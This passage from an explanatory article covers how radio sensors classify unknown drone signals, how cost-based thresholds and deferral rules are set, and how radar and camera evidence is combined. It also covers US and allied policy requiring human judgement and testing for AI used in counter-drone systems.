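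They next added the controller-only scans to training and tried two rules. One used a single threshold, and the other added a third answer, "defer", for scans that were neither clearly linked nor clearly unlinked.

| Training and rule | Linked scans confirmed | Controller-only scans confirmed | Background scans confirmed | Scans deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without controller-only scans, one threshold | 59 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 0 of 20 | None |
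| With controller-only scans, one threshold | 54 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 1 of 20 | None |
| With controller-only scans, deferral allowed | 24 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 59 of 140 |

The deferral rule uses two thresholds. The team set the upper one so that at most 5% of controller-only training scans scored above it, and the lower one so that at most 5% of linked training scans scored below it. A scan above the upper threshold counts as a linked drone, one below the lower threshold counts as no linked drone, and the detector defers the rest. If the upper threshold falls below the lower one, scans between them count as linked drones.

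Allowing deferral cut false confirmations of controller-only scans from 35% to 5%, but it also cut true confirmations from 90% to 40%, and the detector deferred 42.1% of all scans. The share of confirmations that were correct rose from 71% (54 of 76) with one threshold to 89% (24 of 27) with deferral. Most of the 36 linked scans that the detector did not confirm were probably deferred, since the lower threshold limits how many linked scans it may reject. Those drones would still appear on the operator's screen as unresolved.

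Results differed by drone. With its own model, the Hubsan needed no deferral, and the detector confirmed every linked scan and no controller-only scans. For the Mavic Mini, scanning four steps in each band gave 85% confirmation with 30% of scans deferred, while six dwell steps gave 95% with no deferrals. For the Phantom, a single threshold confirmed 70% of both linked and controller-only scans, which is no better than guessing. Deferral lowered these rates to 25% and 5% but left half the scans undecided, and scanning for longer did not help.

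Signal strength explains the difference. Switching on the aircraft raised the power at 5,755 MHz by 25.4 dB for the Mavic Mini and at 5,765 MHz by 14.8 dB for the Hubsan. For a Phantom whose controller stayed connected to a phone, the rise was only 1.6 to 3.8 dB because the aircraft's signal overlapped with those of the controller and phone, as described earlier. Repeating a deferred scan may be worthwhile if the cause was lack of time, but the scan will probably be deferred again if the detector measures the wrong feature.

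Repeating a scan also takes longer than its listening time. On real equipment, the short scan listened for 8 seconds but took 28.9 seconds on average, and the full scan listened for 24 seconds but took 82.9. The extra time was spent starting the receivers, retuning, transferring data and on similar steps.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested only drones that were also in the training data. In the timing trials, single-drone models handled the Hubsan and the Mavic Mini without errors, but a model trained on all three drones deferred or rejected some linked Hubsan scans. A new drone has no model of its own, so the shared model better indicates how a sensor would handle one. The antennas were only 1.5 to 2.5 metres from the equipment, and results at several hundred metres could be quite different.

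### Setting thresholds by the cost of each error

The 5% limits in the deferral rule are a choice about how much error to tolerate. Another way to choose is to put a cost on each error. Let $p$ be the probability that a signal comes from an unseen drone, $M$ the cost of ignoring a real one, $F$ the cost of responding to a harmless signal and $D$ the cost of checking further. If checking settles the question, the average costs of the three options are:

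- $pM$ for dismissing the signal;
- $(1-p)F$ for responding to it;
- $D$ for deferring until someone has checked.

The operator should dismiss the signal when $p < D/M$, respond when $p > 1 - F^{-1}D$, and check it in between.

For example, suppose the loss is 1 unit for a check, 50 for a needless response and 500 for a missed drone. The operator should then dismiss signals with a drone probability below 0.2%, respond to those above 98% and check the rest. In the hourly example, a flagged signal has a 1.9% probability of being an unseen drone, so the operator should check it. An unflagged signal has a probability of about 0.005%, so the operator can ignore it.

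Checking carries a larger loss when a drone gets closer while the operator looks. With these values of $F$ and $M$, a check is never worthwhile if its loss exceeds about 45 units. Above that limit, the best rule is to respond whenever $p$ exceeds $F/(F+M)$, or 9.1%. For a flag, $p$ is below this threshold on a quiet day but 50% during the attack.

The cut-off also depends on the response. The harm to a group of soldiers from taking cover might be only 2 units, which lowers the cut-off to 0.4%. The quiet-day flag would then justify taking cover but not jamming or firing. One rejection threshold cannot suit all these responses equally well, so a sensor that reports a score would be more useful than one that reports only "unknown".

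Comparing the harm of a missed drone with that of a false flag can also settle the choice between rejection thresholds. In the invented test in the first section, the strict setting caught 90% of unknown signals and flagged 30% of known ones, while the moderate setting caught 70% and flagged 10%. Youden's index is the same for both. If there are 1,000 emissions an hour and one comes from an unknown drone, the strict setting produces about 200 more false flags an hour and misses 0.2 fewer drones on average. It is the better choice only if missing a drone is more than about 1,000 times as harmful as making an unnecessary check.

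A fixed limit on error rates, by contrast, ignores how common each kind of signal is. A 5% false confirmation rate may be fine where controllers are rare, but at a flying club with 100 controllers switched on, it would mean about five false alarms.

### Checking a flag with radar or a camera

Another sensor can supply the evidence that a radio flag lacks. The calculation is simplest using odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate. A radio flag multiplies them by 0.95/0.05 = 19.

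The next table continues the hourly example with invented rates for two more sensors. The radar shows a track in the right direction for 80% of real drones and 2% of harmless signals. The camera software reports a drone for 90% of real drones and 1% of harmless signals.

| Evidence so far | Odds multiplied by | Probability of an unseen drone |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.1% |
| Radio flag | 19 | 1.9% |
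| Radio flag and radar track | 40 | 43% |
| Radio flag, radar track and camera | 90 | 98.6% |

With the costs above, this evidence is just enough to justify a response. The multiplication assumes that the sensors make errors independently. That is reasonable for false alarms caused by a router and a passing bird, but less so if the camera only looks where the radar points it, because a bird that caused a false radar detection will already be in the camera's view.

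Failing to confirm a flag is weaker evidence than confirming it. If the radar detects 80% of drones, finding no track cuts the odds that a drone is present to about a fifth of their earlier value. The small radar in the DHS field trials located the drone in only 53% of sorties, and at that rate finding no track roughly halves the odds. That radar also took a median of 122 seconds to locate a drone after it came into line of sight, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 2.4 kilometres in that time. A building can hide the drone from the radar and the camera at the same time, so two failures with the same cause should count as one.

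A radio sensor alone can also direct a camera. According to Lagonsin, the October update lets compatible cameras search along the direction of a radio detection, lock on to the drone and follow it. This avoids radar, whose transmissions could reveal the operator's position. But if the sensor has picked up the controller rather than the drone, the camera will point towards the pilot on the ground, and the aircraft may be elsewhere. A video signal comes from the aircraft itself, unless another aircraft is relaying it.

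DroneShield reports that the update improved the accuracy of its thermal-camera classification by 44%, but without a starting value, this doesn't show how far to trust the camera's classifications. To judge that, an engineer would need the detection and false-alarm rates at the relevant distances.

Larger systems combine many more sources. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Ukraine's battlefield management software, Delta, which takes in data from reconnaissance drones, satellites, acoustic sensors, electronic warfare equipment and civilian reports. Delta also helps units track one another's drones and tell friend from foe. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, so checking an unknown signal against the list of friendly flights may resolve more cases than a better classifier would.

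A passive radio sensor cannot detect a drone that does not transmit, so drones may be present even when the display shows no signals. The probabilities in the table also apply only to drones that transmit, so an estimate of the overall threat has to count the silent ones separately.

A confirmed drone can still be hard to stop. The October update lets operators limit jamming to the frequencies a particular drone can use, which reduces interference with other equipment. For an unseen drone, the only known frequencies are those the sensor has received so far, and the drone's link may be able to switch to others.

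### What the rules require of testing and human judgement

The main US policy on AI in the use of force is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Systems must go through rigorous hardware and software verification. According to the Department's summary, a weapon must also have shown suitable performance and reliability under realistic conditions.

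Whether the directive covers a radio classifier depends on what the classifier controls. The directive applies to lethal and non-lethal force, but the Department of Defense excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A receiver that only displays flags is probably not covered. A system that automatically aims and fires an interceptor after an "unknown" flag would be covered, and one that starts a jammer may be too, because the directive also covers non-kinetic force.

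CSIS argues that this boundary is out of date. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In CSIS's view, software that combines sensor data and assigns targets can do this, so the definition should cover the software as well as the drone or missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also explains that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. CSIS's definition would bring more counter-drone software under the directive's testing rules, but it would still exclude a display that leaves every decision to a person, even if the display's flags were misleading.

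The text is also under revision. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews afterwards. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, so the 2023 wording may not last. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions. For a drone classifier, those conditions include signals from drone types absent from its training data. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct the system when needed.

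Members of Congress want firmer limits. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the defence secretary in a letter what would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or restricted human judgement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

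Other countries word the requirement differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, lists three versions of the policy among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same body of law. A sensor shared within a coalition may therefore need to meet more than one of them.

These documents leave developers and commanders to decide what "realistic conditions" and "appropriate" judgement mean for a particular sensor. A realistic test would need recordings from unfamiliar sites, controllers without aircraft, harmless devices the sensor has not seen before, and about as much radio traffic as it will meet in use. The share of flags that are correct would be worth reporting alongside the unknown rejection rate.

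An operator needs time as well as authority to judge a flag. In the hourly example, the sensor raises a flag about every 71 seconds. An operator who must approve or dismiss each one before the next arrives may formally make every decision but have little time to consider any of them. Grouping repeated flags from one emitter, showing whether radar or a camera also detects a drone, and displaying how often past flags were correct would each give the operator more information to judge by.

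In an October report by a congressional watchdog, officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects that use AI did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

The Pentagon is trying to deploy counter-drone equipment faster. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September memorandum in which US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reviewers to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. The memorandum also calls for a single approval process that would cut the time needed to authorise tested and validated systems to operate from months to days or weeks. A shared store of technical data and hazard assessments, run by the counter-drone task force JIATF-401, could spare units from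 repeating the same safety work.

*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) explains that the same memorandum also requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. These records show the harm a missed drone can do. To set a threshold, an operator would also need records of needless responses, such as jamming that disrupted a town's Wi-Fi in response to a new camera's signal.
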